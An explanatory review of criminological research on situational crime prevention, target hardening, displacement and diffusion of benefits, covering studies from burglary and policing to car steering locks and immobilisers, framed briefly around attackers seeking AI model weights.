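# Situational crime prevention, target hardening and the displacement of attackers

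## What are situational crime prevention, target hardening and displacement?

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the setting in which it happens, so that a crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. One form of it is target hardening, which means making a particular target physically or technically harder to attack, for example by fitting better locks to a house. Suppose that half the owners on a street fit new locks. A burglar may give up, learn to beat the locks, or go to a house without them. If he goes to another house, the owners with new locks are safer, but the street as a whole may be no safer. Criminologists call this displacement, which means that crime occurs elsewhere, at another time or in another form because a measure blocked it. Economists call it substitution.

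The same question arises for state attackers who want to steal the weights of an AI model. State attackers are hacking or intelligence units that work for a government, and groups that a government directs. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If one AI developer makes its weights harder to steal, state attackers might turn to its suppliers or to a less secure developer. No study has measured displacement among AI labs, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of attacker.

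### Why a lock might change a burglar's mind

The situational approach took shape in the 1970s at the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department. The criminologist Ronald Clarke was its main architect. Clarke (1997) recounts in *Situational Crime Prevention* that researchers at the unit had been studying young offenders in probation hostels and training schools. A boy's chance of absconding or reoffending while he lived there seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. The researchers reasoned that opportunity might matter as much outside institutions as it did inside them.

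Clarke's definition of situational crime prevention is narrower than the everyday idea of "security". It covers measures that target highly specific forms of crime, change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. Even "burglary" is not specific enough. In one British city, Poyner and Webb found that thieves after cash and jewellery mostly came on foot to older houses near the centre, while those after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, where they could park close enough to carry the goods but not so close as to attract attention. Poyner and Webb proposed better security and surveillance at the point of entry for the inner city, and mostly ways of keeping parking places and roadways in view for the suburbs.

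Two theories explain why such measures might work. Derek Cornish and Clarke developed the rational choice perspective in the 1980s. They assumed that offenders want ordinary things (money, status, sex, excitement) and make choices, often crude and hurried ones, about how to get them. They borrowed from economic theories of crime but dropped the assumption that offenders carefully calculate their advantage. They assumed only that a burglar, with little time, limited ability and poor information, takes some account of effort, risk and reward.

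A lock can prevent burglaries without being unbeatable. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on the approach, explains that this is because offenders differ in how much they value what a crime yields. A small rise in effort deters burglars who found the house barely worth the trouble before the locks went on, while those who valued it highly carry on. Cornish and Clarke also separated the decision to take up a kind of crime from the decision to commit a particular one. Locks mainly affect the second decision. A man may drift into burglary over months but choose a house in a minute, based on what he can see from the pavement.

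In Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activity theory, published in 1979, a predatory crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. A guardian can be a neighbour, a caretaker or somebody at home. Cohen and Felson examined how ordinary life brings offenders and unguarded targets together, rather than what motivates offenders. They attributed much of the rise in American household burglary between 1960 and 1970 to homes standing empty during the day and to televisions becoming light enough to carry. By this account, burglary can rise or fall without any change in people's inclination to commit crime. The textbook chapter adds that a guardian's credibility matters more than its capability, since a dummy camera may deter a thief who believes it is real.

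Clarke sorted the practical measures by the judgement each is meant to alter. He listed twelve techniques in 1992 and sixteen in 1997. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) extended the list to 25 techniques in five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks, anti-robbery screens, entry phones |
| Increase the risks | Street lighting, burglar alarms, two clerks in a late-night shop |
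| Reduce the rewards | Removable car radios, ink tags that ruin stolen clothes |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival fans, efficient queues |
| Remove excuses | "Shoplifting is stealing" signs, roadside speed displays |

Target hardening, the first technique in the first group, strengthens the target of a crime or the barrier around it. Access control, in the same group, keeps people out of a place. Cornish and Clarke added the newest group, on provocations, after Richard Wortley objected that a setting can create the motive for a crime as well as the chance to commit it, as when crowding in a pub leads to a fight. They adopted many of his techniques but doubted how widely they would apply. They argued that most provocations work slowly, on people who cannot get away from them, while someone already willing to offend needs only one opportunity.

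### Six ways for crime to move

Smith, Wolanin and Worthington (2003), in *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement*, list six kinds of displacement. On the street with the new locks they would look like this:

- Place: the burglar moves to another street, where nobody has changed the locks.
- Time: he comes on summer afternoons, when residents leave the back door open.
- Target: he stays on the street and breaks into a house with an old lock.
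- Tactic: he enters the same house through a window.
- Crime type: he takes up shoplifting.
- Perpetrator: he stops, and a cleaner with a key steals from the house.

Not everyone counts the last of these as displacement. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, uses the word only for changes that offenders make so that they can go on offending. When new people step in, the guide calls it "replacement". The distinction matters to a researcher following one burglar, but hardly to the householder, who loses the same things either way.

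A single case can involve more than one kind of displacement. In their work on computer crime, Smith and colleagues describe outsiders who can no longer break into a network remotely, so they bribe or threaten an employee, or plant one. Smith and colleagues class this as tactical displacement because the same outsiders want the same data by another route. It is also perpetrator displacement because a different person now carries out the theft.

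*Situational measures and mechanisms* distinguishes displacement, which is a response to a particular crime being blocked at a particular place and time, from adaptation. Displacement can begin the night a new lock is installed. Adaptation is slower and gradually makes a measure less effective, as when a burglar spends two years learning to pick the lock. The criminologist Paul Ekblom has compared adaptation to an evolutionary arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last improvement.

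How much displacement matters depends on what the offender does instead. Barr and Pease, in a 1990 review, called displacement benign when it leaves things better than before the measure and malign when it leaves them worse. The comparison is of total harm, not only the number of crimes. In the police guide's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur in another, so there are 50 fewer in all. Harm could also fall without a drop in the number of crimes, if the burglar takes to shoplifting or if burglaries that used to hit the same few households are spread across many.

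Malign displacement usually involves escalation or a weaker victim. Clarke notes that after the New York subway bullet-proofed its token booths, some attackers set booths alight with gasoline. If better-off households buy new locks, burglary may shift to neighbours who own less and would find stolen goods harder to replace. A public programme that hardened the poorest and most burgled houses first would instead tend to push any displaced burglary towards people better able to protect themselves.

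### Two predictions

The main objection to situational prevention is that displacement is always complete. Criminologists sometimes call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like a fluid under pressure, which comes out elsewhere in the same quantity when it is blocked at one point. On this view, motivation is fixed, and the setting determines only where and when people offend. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, people who reason this way assume either that the urge to offend builds up until the offender must release it, or that professional criminals and drug addicts need a certain income from crime and will get it somehow. Few criminologists have defended the view in so strict a form, and many statements of it come from writers who go on to reject it.

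The manual argues that there is no evidence of any such urge, and that offenders may prefer to keep their income but do not need to. Bank robbers, like anyone else, may have to live on less when robbery becomes harder. This is a fair answer to the claim that displacement must be total, but a weaker one to the claim that it will be large for some offenders, since people differ in how much income they will give up before they look for another source.

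On the opportunity view, many blocked offenders commit fewer crimes. Clarke traces the disagreement to whether opportunity is one of the causes of crime or only determines when and where it occurs. If it is a cause, reducing it should reduce crime; otherwise, crime should just move. One argument for the opportunity view is that alternatives take effort and add risk. Offenders know the areas around their homes, workplaces and usual haunts, and the routes between them. Elsewhere, a burglar has to search, may find nothing, and is less sure which houses are empty and which neighbours watch. John Eck inferred from this what he called familiarity decay, in which an offender is less likely to take an opportunity the further it lies from the places he routinely visits.

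An alternative can be unsuitable for reasons other than distance. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, developed the idea of "choice-structuring properties", the features that make a crime suit some people and not others, such as the skill it takes, the likely takings or the thrill. A teenager who steals cars for the excitement of driving them gains little from stealing an unlocked bicycle. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, a review of the research, combined the two ideas and said that offenders are most likely to move to targets they already know, or to crimes that share these features with the one that was blocked.

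Clarke and Weisburd point out in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) that the theories therefore imply different amounts of displacement. If crime is driven by offenders' dispositions, all blocked crime should move elsewhere. In routine activity theory, the volume of crime depends on targets and guardians as much as on offenders, so fewer open targets should mean fewer crimes, and there is no reason to expect the prevented crimes to reappear. Rational choice theory implies an amount in between, because a burglar moves to another crime if it offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate rise in risk or effort, and otherwise settles for less.

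By that test, the half-locked street is close to the worst case for a defender. The burglar already knows the house next door, which holds the same sort of goods behind a lock he can already open. We should expect displacement there on the opportunity view too, because offenders make the easiest changes first. The two views differ in what they predict when every house in the neighbourhood has the new lock. On the hydraulic view, the burglar travels across town or switches to another kind of crime, while on the opportunity view many burglaries never happen.

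The criminologist Nick Tilley has offered a thought experiment against the hydraulic view, which holds that the total amount of crime is fixed. If all existing security were removed, including every lock, guard, alarm and password, almost anyone would expect crime to rise. Anyone who expects this must also accept that adding the security reduced crime, and therefore that the total is not fixed.

The argument is limited, though, because it concerns all security at once, while displacement arises when security is uneven. Locks in general could prevent a great deal of burglary even if the locks on any one house only sent the burglar next door. The argument also doesn't show who would commit the extra crimes. Many might be committed by ordinary people whom a flimsy barrier had kept honest, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about determined professionals. How much crime a given measure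 displaces is an empirical question, and evaluations have usually found displacement to be partial.

### When protection spreads

The houses without new locks could also become safer. Clarke and Weisburd called this diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime among targets, places, times or offences that the measure did not cover. Earlier researchers had noticed it under names such as the "halo", "free rider" and "bonus" effects, but had often treated it as a curiosity. Clarke and Weisburd described it as the reverse of displacement and proposed two mechanisms, both of which depend on what offenders believe.

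One mechanism is deterrence. Offenders overestimate how far a new risk of getting caught extends, and so avoid targets that carry no extra risk. For example, a man who makes obscene calls cannot know which households have caller-ID, which displays the number of an incoming call, so any call might reveal his number. This kind of deterrence depends on offenders not knowing which targets are protected. Clarke and Weisburd observe that car owners who pay for a hidden tracking device like to advertise it with a sticker, which helps thieves find cars without one. They suggest fitting trackers to a random selection of cars in high-risk areas and telling only the local police which ones. The effect may also fade, because offenders can discover that the risk is smaller than they thought.

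The other mechanism is discouragement, which works by making burglars expect more effort or less reward. On a housing estate where most homes have coin-fed gas or electricity meters, a burglar can expect to find cash wherever he breaks in. If the landlord replaces some of the meters, he can no longer count on that, and the whole estate becomes less attractive, including the homes that still have coin-fed meters. New locks might work similarly on a burglar who used to try doors until one gave way. If half of the locks now hold, he may stop bothering with the street. This reason to leave doesn't apply to a burglar who can tell old locks from new ones at a glance.

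Displacement and diffusion can occur together. The net effect of a measure is the crime it prevents directly, plus what diffusion prevents, minus what displacement adds. Suppose the new locks prevent ten burglaries a year at the houses that have them, four of those move to the houses with old locks, and discouragement prevents three others there. The street then has nine fewer burglaries, and the unprotected houses have one more. Someone counting burglaries at the unprotected houses would see only that increase of one, which would also appear if a single burglary had moved and nobody had been discouraged.

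## How often does crime move when it is blocked?

When a measure blocks crime in one place, some of it may move, but researchers have seldom found that all of it does. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers counted signs of displacement in 26% of the tests for it and signs of diffusion, where crime also falls beyond the measure's target, in 27%. Nearly half of those tests looked for movement to other places, usually nearby, which is the easiest kind to measure, so there is much better evidence on offenders who move nearby than on those who change their target or method.

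### Three areas and a ratio

Researchers can rarely follow blocked offenders, so they count crimes before and after the measure in three areas. The treated area receives the measure. The catchment area, usually a ring around the treated area, is where displaced crime would most likely appear. The control area resembles the treated area but is beyond the measure's reach, so researchers use it to estimate how crime would have changed without the measure.

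Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined the three pairs of counts into a single number, the weighted displacement quotient. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated, catchment and control areas. The subscript 0 means before the measure and 1 means after. The first bracket is the change in crime in the catchment area relative to the control area, and the second is the same change for the treated area.

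Suppose crimes in the treated area fall from 200 to 120 a year and crimes in the catchment area rise from 300 to 320, while the control area stays at 1,000. The catchment ratio rises by 0.02, from 0.30 to 0.32, and the treated ratio falls by 0.08, from 0.20 to 0.12. Dividing 0.02 by −0.08 gives −0.25. The measure prevents 80 crimes in the treated area, but 20 more occur in the catchment area, so a quarter of the prevented crime moves and the net reduction is 60 crimes.

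A quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented. At −1, the catchment area gained as many crimes as the treated area lost. Below −1, it gained more, so the two areas combined were worse off. A quotient above 0 means diffusion, because crime also fell in the catchment area, and above 1 it fell by more there than in the treated area. These interpretations assume that the measure worked. If crime rose in both areas relative to the control, the quotient would also be positive, and the failure could be mistaken for diffusion.

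The quotient depends heavily on what happens in the control area. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, with the same counts in the other two areas, we would have expected 270 crimes in the catchment area rather than 300. The 320 that occurred would then suggest much more displacement, and the quotient would drop to −0.83. If crime in the control area had risen to 1,100, we would have expected 330 crimes in the catchment area. The quotient would be +0.1, and the same 320 crimes would count as a small diffusion of benefits.

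The quotient also doesn't include a margin of error. Two yearly counts of about 300 crimes will often differ by 25 or so by chance alone, which is more than the rise of 20 in the example. Cahill calls the measure descriptive for this sort of reason, and recommends it to local officials who lack the data or training for more elaborate methods. In a study of rebuilt public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., Cahill calculated quotients over several periods for two rings around each site, one reaching 1,000 feet and the other 2,000. The Washington results consistently pointed to diffusion. In Milwaukee, some quotients showed displacement and others did not, so an evaluator who picked one ring and one period could have reported displacement or no displacement.

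### What the reviews found

John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993. Three showed substantial displacement and the rest showed little or none, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

A year later Hesseling's *Displacement* covered 55 studies, of which 49 were evaluations of preventive measures and six were based on interviews with offenders. Some displacement was found in 33 studies and none in 22, six of which reported diffusion. No study reported complete displacement. All three studies of target hardening found some displacement. Car thieves turned to older cars without steering locks, post-office robbers changed their methods, and burglars on an estate with new window and door security turned to privately owned homes there and to neighbouring areas.

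Hesseling accepted the original evaluators' judgements of whether displacement had occurred, and some evaluators ruled it out too readily. After a police campaign in Washington, D.C., reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. The evaluators concluded that no displacement had occurred, and Hesseling counted the study among the 22. The suburban rise may have had other causes, but if all of it came from the city, it would offset 45% of the fall. Many of the studies were too weakly designed to settle whether crime had moved. By Hesseling's classification, 30 of the 55 had no comparison group, and half of those also had no data from before the measure was introduced.

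Guerette and Bowers used a larger and more uniform set of studies. They began with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, 102 of which had checked for displacement or diffusion. One evaluation could contribute several tests, such as one for movement to nearby streets and another for a switch from burglary to car theft. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two people independently read each test and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

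| Type | Tests | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied in the bottom row because diffusion was well ahead in the tests for movement between places. In the other 300 tests, displacement turned up in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Even so, people often cite the bottom row as evidence that diffusion is as common as displacement.

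Researchers found target displacement in 33% of tests and displacement to other places in 23%, but they tested for target displacement less than a third as often. The difference could be due to chance, because there were only 80 tests for target displacement and several came from the same studies. Researchers may also have looked for it mainly where they had reason to expect it. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that offenders who stay in an area leave its unprotected targets alone.

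The 26% is the share of tests that showed any sign of displacement. Most of the evaluations included too little data to compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented. Guerette and Bowers could make that comparison in 13 studies. Where crime moved to nearby places, the amount was on average smaller than the reduction in the treated area. Evaluators of the New Deal for Communities, a British neighbourhood renewal programme, examined 383 zones around the treated neighbourhoods and found diffusion in 23% of them, displacement in 2% and neither in the rest.

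Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police tactics. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed these tactics, including crackdowns and extra patrols in small areas, in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. They pooled the 16 evaluations with usable data and found that crime generally fell in the treated areas, and that the benefits were at least as likely to spread to the surrounding areas as crime was to move there.

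Small areas might be a special case, since a crackdown on one block leaves many similar blocks nearby, some of them outside the catchment area. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) therefore reviewed 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas. Its meta-analysis of 20 of these studies found a significant fall in crime where the measures applied, but no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

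The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because they include some of the same studies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades systematic reviews, rates its confidence in the reviews by Bowers and colleagues and by Telep and colleagues as "low".

A more recent review has much higher figures. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, gathered studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some. Of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found some.

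Much of the difference from the 2009 figures comes from counting studies rather than tests. A study that found displacement in one of its five tests adds one positive result out of five to Guerette and Bowers's total, but CREST counts it as a study with displacement. If each test had an independent 26% chance of a positive result, a study with three tests would show some displacement about 60% of the time. CREST also included police patrols, which Guerette and Bowers had mostly excluded. Patrols and other surveillance accounted for half of the 28 studies in which crime moved to another place.

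CREST concludes from the two percentages that diffusion is the more likely outcome. But fewer studies reported on diffusion than on displacement, and those that did may be a biased sample. Researchers routinely check for displacement because critics ask about it, but many may report on diffusion only after noticing that crime fell nearby. The diffusion rate may be as high as 91% because studies that found no diffusion seldom mentioned it. More of CREST's studies found displacement (38) than diffusion (30).

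### Watching the next street in Jersey City

An evaluation designed to show whether a measure works is usually poor at detecting displacement. Weisburd and Green argued this in *Measuring immediate spatial displacement* (1995), using a police experiment in Minneapolis as their example. If, for example, police concentrate on a block with 200 crimes a year and 20 of those crimes move into a surrounding district that already has 3,000, the fall on the block is easy to see, but the district's total rises by less than 1%.

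David Weisburd later led a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, with displacement as its main question. The team published a detailed report in 2004 and a journal article, *Does crime just move around the corner?*, in 2006. According to *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010), the researchers looked for small areas with a lot of crime and no physical barrier around them. The surrounding area needed enough crime for a fall to be visible, but not so much that it would hide a rise. They also preferred crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to continue. They chose one area with prostitution and another with drug dealing and violence. They dropped a third site, for burglary, because the police did not apply the measures there consistently.

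Police then sharply increased enforcement in the two areas. The number of narcotics officers in the drug area rose from two to nine, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. In the prostitution area, officers made arrests and ran undercover operations against clients, and the city fenced off a patch of woodland. The researchers drew two catchment rings around each target area, and these rings were to receive no extra policing. Officers carried maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest outside them. Twelve trained observers watched the streets for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times, so the results did not depend on what victims reported or what police chose to record.

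In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three incidents per observation to one. It also fell in the catchment rings, by 38% to 64% depending on the ring and the period, after adjustment for citywide trends. Observed drug activity fell by 55% in its target area in the first month. The falls in the rings around it were also large, but the numbers there were small and none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. Disorder, such as public drinking and loud disputes, fell significantly in the drug area and in both of its rings.

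This is good evidence that street prostitution did not simply move to nearby streets, but weaker evidence about why. Police had taken some offenders off the streets for long periods, and Weisburd and colleagues think some of these people had also been working in the catchment rings. If so, their removal would have reduced crime there even if nobody still free had been deterred. Locks do not have this effect, because a burglar who is turned away remains free to offend elsewhere. The study also had no comparison sites, so its adjustment for wider trends had to rely on emergency calls from the rest of the city.

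The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested in the two areas. Only three of the prostitutes (about 10%) and six of those from the drug site (12%) said they had moved elsewhere. Most lived close by and knew the streets, and dealers said working in another group's territory could get them killed. These percentages are probably too low, because someone who had moved away was unlikely to be arrested in the target area and included in the sample.

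More often, people stayed and changed how they worked. Some prostitutes arranged to meet clients in advance so they did not have to wait on the street, and several began working very late or very early. The observers could count only what happened in the open, so part of the measured fall may be business that had become less visible. Weisburd and colleagues consider even this an improvement because it means less disorder on the street and probably less offending overall.

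### What burglars say they do

Interviews can reveal changes that area counts miss. In 1984 Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published interviews in which they asked 128 imprisoned burglars what they did when they could not complete a break-in. According to *Displacement*, nearly half said this had never happened to them. Among the rest, 43% said they had gone on to commit the crime elsewhere, 41% had given up, temporarily or for good, and 16% said it depended on the circumstances. Those who had gone on to commit the crime elsewhere were therefore less than a quarter of all the burglars interviewed.

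In a 1991 study of Dutch burglars by Van Burik and colleagues, 72% of those who had failed to get into a house said they had chosen another. Asked what they would do if they could not complete a burglary, 30% said they would look for another target, 36% said they would turn to other crimes, 25% said they would use other methods and 4% said they would stop. By contrast, Cromwell and colleagues interviewed 30 active burglars addicted to drugs and found that a burglar put off by a neighbour or an alarm was about as likely to drop the plan as to find another house. Some borrowed money, sold something of their own or went shoplifting instead.

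Burglars in prison are a poor sample of all potential burglars because they are likely to be more committed than average. Hesseling doubts that half to two-thirds of all offenders would displace as these groups did. But this bias makes the sample useful for studying committed offenders. The results suggest that displacement is considerably more common among them than the area studies imply, though still not universal.

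The percentages also can't be compared directly with a displacement quotient, because the interviews measure a reaction to one failed attempt, while the quotient measures the change in an area's crime over months or years. A burglar who moves to another house that night may find it locked too, and one who gives up may be back the next week.

### Bogotá and Fortaleza

The best-known recent challenge to the optimistic view comes from Bogotá, where Christopher Blattman and his co-authors ran a randomised trial of policing in 2016. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (Zhong, 2024) describes the design. Of the city's 136,984 street segments, 1,919 were crime hot spots, and a lottery picked 756 of these for extra patrols. For eight months, police time on those streets rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day. Some hot spots also received better municipal services, such as rubbish collection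 and street light repairs.

*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) reports that Blattman and his co-authors found the patrols had a negligible direct effect on crime in the treated streets, and estimated that about 872 crimes had moved to streets within 250 metres. They found significant displacement of property crime but not of violent crime. The quotient is not useful here because it divides by the fall in crime in the treated area, which was close to zero. Each hot spot has many streets around it, so a rise too small to notice on any one street can add up to hundreds of crimes.

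Such a total also depends on how researchers distinguish a small rise from chance. A common method is to repeat the random assignment of patrols many times on a computer and count how often this produces a pattern as strong as the real one. Zhong points out that the standard version tests whether the patrols had any effect, so a positive result could reflect a change on the patrolled streets, on neighbouring streets, or on both. Using a new version that isolates the effect on neighbouring streets, Zhong found displacement of violent crime that was significant only at the weak 10% level, and no significant displacement of property crime.

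That is the reverse of the original finding, which matters for theory because displaced property crime would be much easier to explain than displaced violence. People who steal for money may look for another chance, whereas many assaults arise on the spot and need not happen elsewhere. Bogotá shows that displacement can outweigh the direct benefit of a measure, but the disagreement leaves considerable doubt about which crimes moved.

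Carvalho and Guerra studied surprise police roadblocks in Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil. State highway police set up 3,423 of them in 2012 and 2013, each lasting five or six hours, and searched about 100 vehicles at each. Violent crime nearby fell by 35% on average during a roadblock. It rose by 6% just after the police left, which looks like some offenders briefly delaying their crimes, but was lower than normal two to three days later. These two effects cancelled out, so there was no significant displacement in time. Carvalho and Guerra also found no movement of violent crime to blocks within 1.5 kilometres.

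The police chose the sites for road safety rather than in response to crime, so some other change is less likely to explain the fall, although the roadblocks were not randomly assigned. Carvalho and Guerra suggest that displacement was small because offenders could not predict where or when the next roadblock would appear. If so, the result applies more to hidden or shifting protection than to locks, which stay in place and can become familiar to burglars.

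The findings of other recent policing studies also differ. Carvalho and Guerra cite a 2024 evaluation from Dallas, where violent crime fell by 11% in the targeted hot spots with no evidence that it moved elsewhere, and an earlier one from Newark, New Jersey, where foot patrols displaced robbery to other places and times.

### Moves that the counts can miss

A catchment ring can reveal displacement only if offenders stay nearby. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that some may move to another jurisdiction from which the evaluator has no data. Widening the ring doesn't solve the problem, because the same few displaced crimes are harder to detect in a much larger total.

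Police protection in Buenos Aires shows how hard displacement is to measure. After the terrorist attack on the AMIA, a Jewish community centre, the authorities posted guards at institutions across the city, and car theft fell sharply on the guarded blocks. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) reanalyses data from 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, home to 6.9% of the city's population. Even with data that detailed, it could not establish whether the thieves had moved to other parts of the city, because nobody observed where they went. Displacement is even harder to measure for attackers who work over the internet, since their next target may be on another continent and researchers cannot look for it in a surrounding area.

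To detect a change of target or method, an evaluator of a burglary scheme has to know which homes had the new lock and how the burglars got in, and monthly burglary totals don't include either. This helps to explain why only 129 of Guerette and Bowers's 572 tests dealt with target or tactic. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield examined points of entry after a scheme had closed off the backs of a group of houses. They found that more burglars were coming in at the front, although burglary still fell substantially overall. The literature contains even fewer examples of a change in who commits the crime. CREST found one at the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after security improved.

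An early evaluation can miss both delayed displacement and the fading of benefits. In the scheme that Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield studied, burglars did not switch to the front of the house straight away, so an early evaluation would have missed the change. In 1965 New York more than doubled its subway police and put the extra officers on trains and stations from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell at all hours, including those with no extra patrols, so an evaluation that ended after six months would have found only a diffusion of benefits. The benefit began to fade after about eight months, and daytime robberies then rose faster than those at night.

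Some errors exaggerate displacement. Hesseling warns in *Displacement* that researchers who see crime rise near a protected area tend to assume the measure caused it, when the cause may be an increase in the number of offenders or a new shopping centre. A good control area reduces this risk, but many of the older studies had none.

Unreported crime can make displacement look rarer than it is. Most evaluators count the offences that police record, and people report burglary far more reliably than shoplifting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives shoplifting and internet fraud as examples of crimes that an offender could switch to unnoticed. If a burglar takes up either, police figures may show the drop in burglary but not the new offences.

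## When does a hardened target send thieves to other targets?

Thieves are most likely to switch from a hardened target to another when many similar targets are unprotected and the thieves can tell which ones. Skilled and committed offenders are harder to deter than casual ones, and may find another method or pay an insider. The best evidence on hardening comes from car theft, because manufacturers have added protection to millions of cars at known dates and owners report nearly every theft.

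### Locks on every car, or only on new ones

A steering-column lock engages when the driver removes the key, so a thief who gets the engine running still cannot steer. West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and all but the slowest motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of existing vehicles a year to fit one. Manufacturers there chose the steering lock. British manufacturers agreed with the government to fit locks to all new cars from 1971, but owners did not have to add them to cars already on the road. Unprotected cars therefore remained available to thieves for years in Britain but only briefly in West Germany.

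Mayhew and colleagues evaluated the British scheme in the Home Office's *Crime as Opportunity* (1976). They used the records of 23 police stations to sample cars that thieves had taken in London in 1969 and 1973. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9% of those taken to 5.1%, even though they made up a slightly larger share of cars on the road in 1973. The risk to a new car fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to an older car nearly doubled. Among commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which the agreement did not cover, new ones became a slightly larger share of thefts, so thieves had not simply lost interest in new vehicles.

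The number of thefts that moved from new cars to old ones is harder to estimate, because vehicle theft was rising anyway. The national total was 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. If it would have risen as much without the locks, another theft replaced each one they prevented, but if it would have risen more, the locks reduced the total. The London figures are consistent with either possibility.

*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that thefts of all motor vehicles in West Germany were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960 and stayed lower until the end of the decade, although the number of vehicles was growing fast. The Home Office study had reported a much larger fall for cars alone, but this was a counting error, because the German figures included motorcycles before 1963 and left them out afterwards. Nobody therefore knows how far car theft fell at first. Webb's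 later figures show that the theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles went on falling through the 1970s.

German thieves could still steal mopeds, because the lock rules exempted slow ones and a thief can lift a light moped or wheel a locked one away. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles outnumbered car thefts by 1973 and made up 70% of all vehicle thefts by 1980. Webb thinks some thieves may have switched from cars, although the locks may also have worked badly on two-wheelers. Germany then introduced a helmet law, which made a thief without a helmet conspicuous, and moped and motorcycle theft dropped steeply. Car theft did not rise. Webb thinks this supports the idea that protecting every car at once had ended a habit of car theft among young people, so few were ready to take it up again.

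Mayhew and colleagues expected displacement in Britain to shrink as owners scrapped their old, unprotected cars. In 1973 thieves took about one in 32 of these cars in London. To take the same number from the smaller stock forecast for 1980, they would have had to take one in 13, and the researchers doubted that owners or insurers would tolerate that risk. Between 1980 and 1990, theft of vehicles in England and Wales rose 21%, from 169 to 204 per 10,000 registered vehicles, while theft of property from vehicles doubled. Webb concludes that the locks had helped to limit vehicle theft.

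A growing share of stolen British vehicles was never recovered. Joyriders usually abandon a car, while professionals sell it or break it up for parts, so this suggests that the locks deterred casual thieves more than professionals. Owners probably faked some of these thefts to claim insurance.

### Engine immobilisers

Old cars attract more thieves than new ones even when they have the same locks, partly because their owners are poorer and more likely to park on the street in high-crime areas. This weakens any comparison of new cars with old ones. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, the economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013) avoided the problem using Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 for 24 common models. An electronic immobiliser prevents a car from starting without its key, so a thief cannot hot-wire it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and manufacturers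 made it standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard could therefore compare theft rates while allowing for a car's model, its age and the year.

Cars with an immobiliser had about half the theft rate of comparable cars without one, partly because thieves turned to the unprotected cars. After a protected version of a model went on sale, the theft rate of its older, unprotected versions rose by about 30%. That estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could be close to zero.

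The working paper reports these effects as 72% and 26%, but these are its estimates on a logarithmic scale, −0.72 and 0.26, which approximate percentages well only when they are small. It then subtracts 26 from 72 to get a net reduction in theft of 46%, and says that a little under a third of the fall shifted to older cars, although 26 is 36% of 72. The subtraction is also rough because it gives protected and unprotected cars equal weight, and the mix on the road changed every year. The published article, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%. Displacement of around a third is a fair estimate from this evidence, with a wide margin on either side.

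The immobiliser worked best on the cars that thieves had stolen least. It cut theft of the smallest and cheapest models by about half. For executive cars, which had about four times the theft rate of the smallest cars beforehand, the estimated cut was 15% and could have been due to chance. Dutch police investigators attributed the difference to joyriders taking cheap cars off the street and professionals taking expensive ones to sell. *Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation*, which covers 16 studies from four countries, also found that immobilisers usually reduced temporary theft more than permanent theft.

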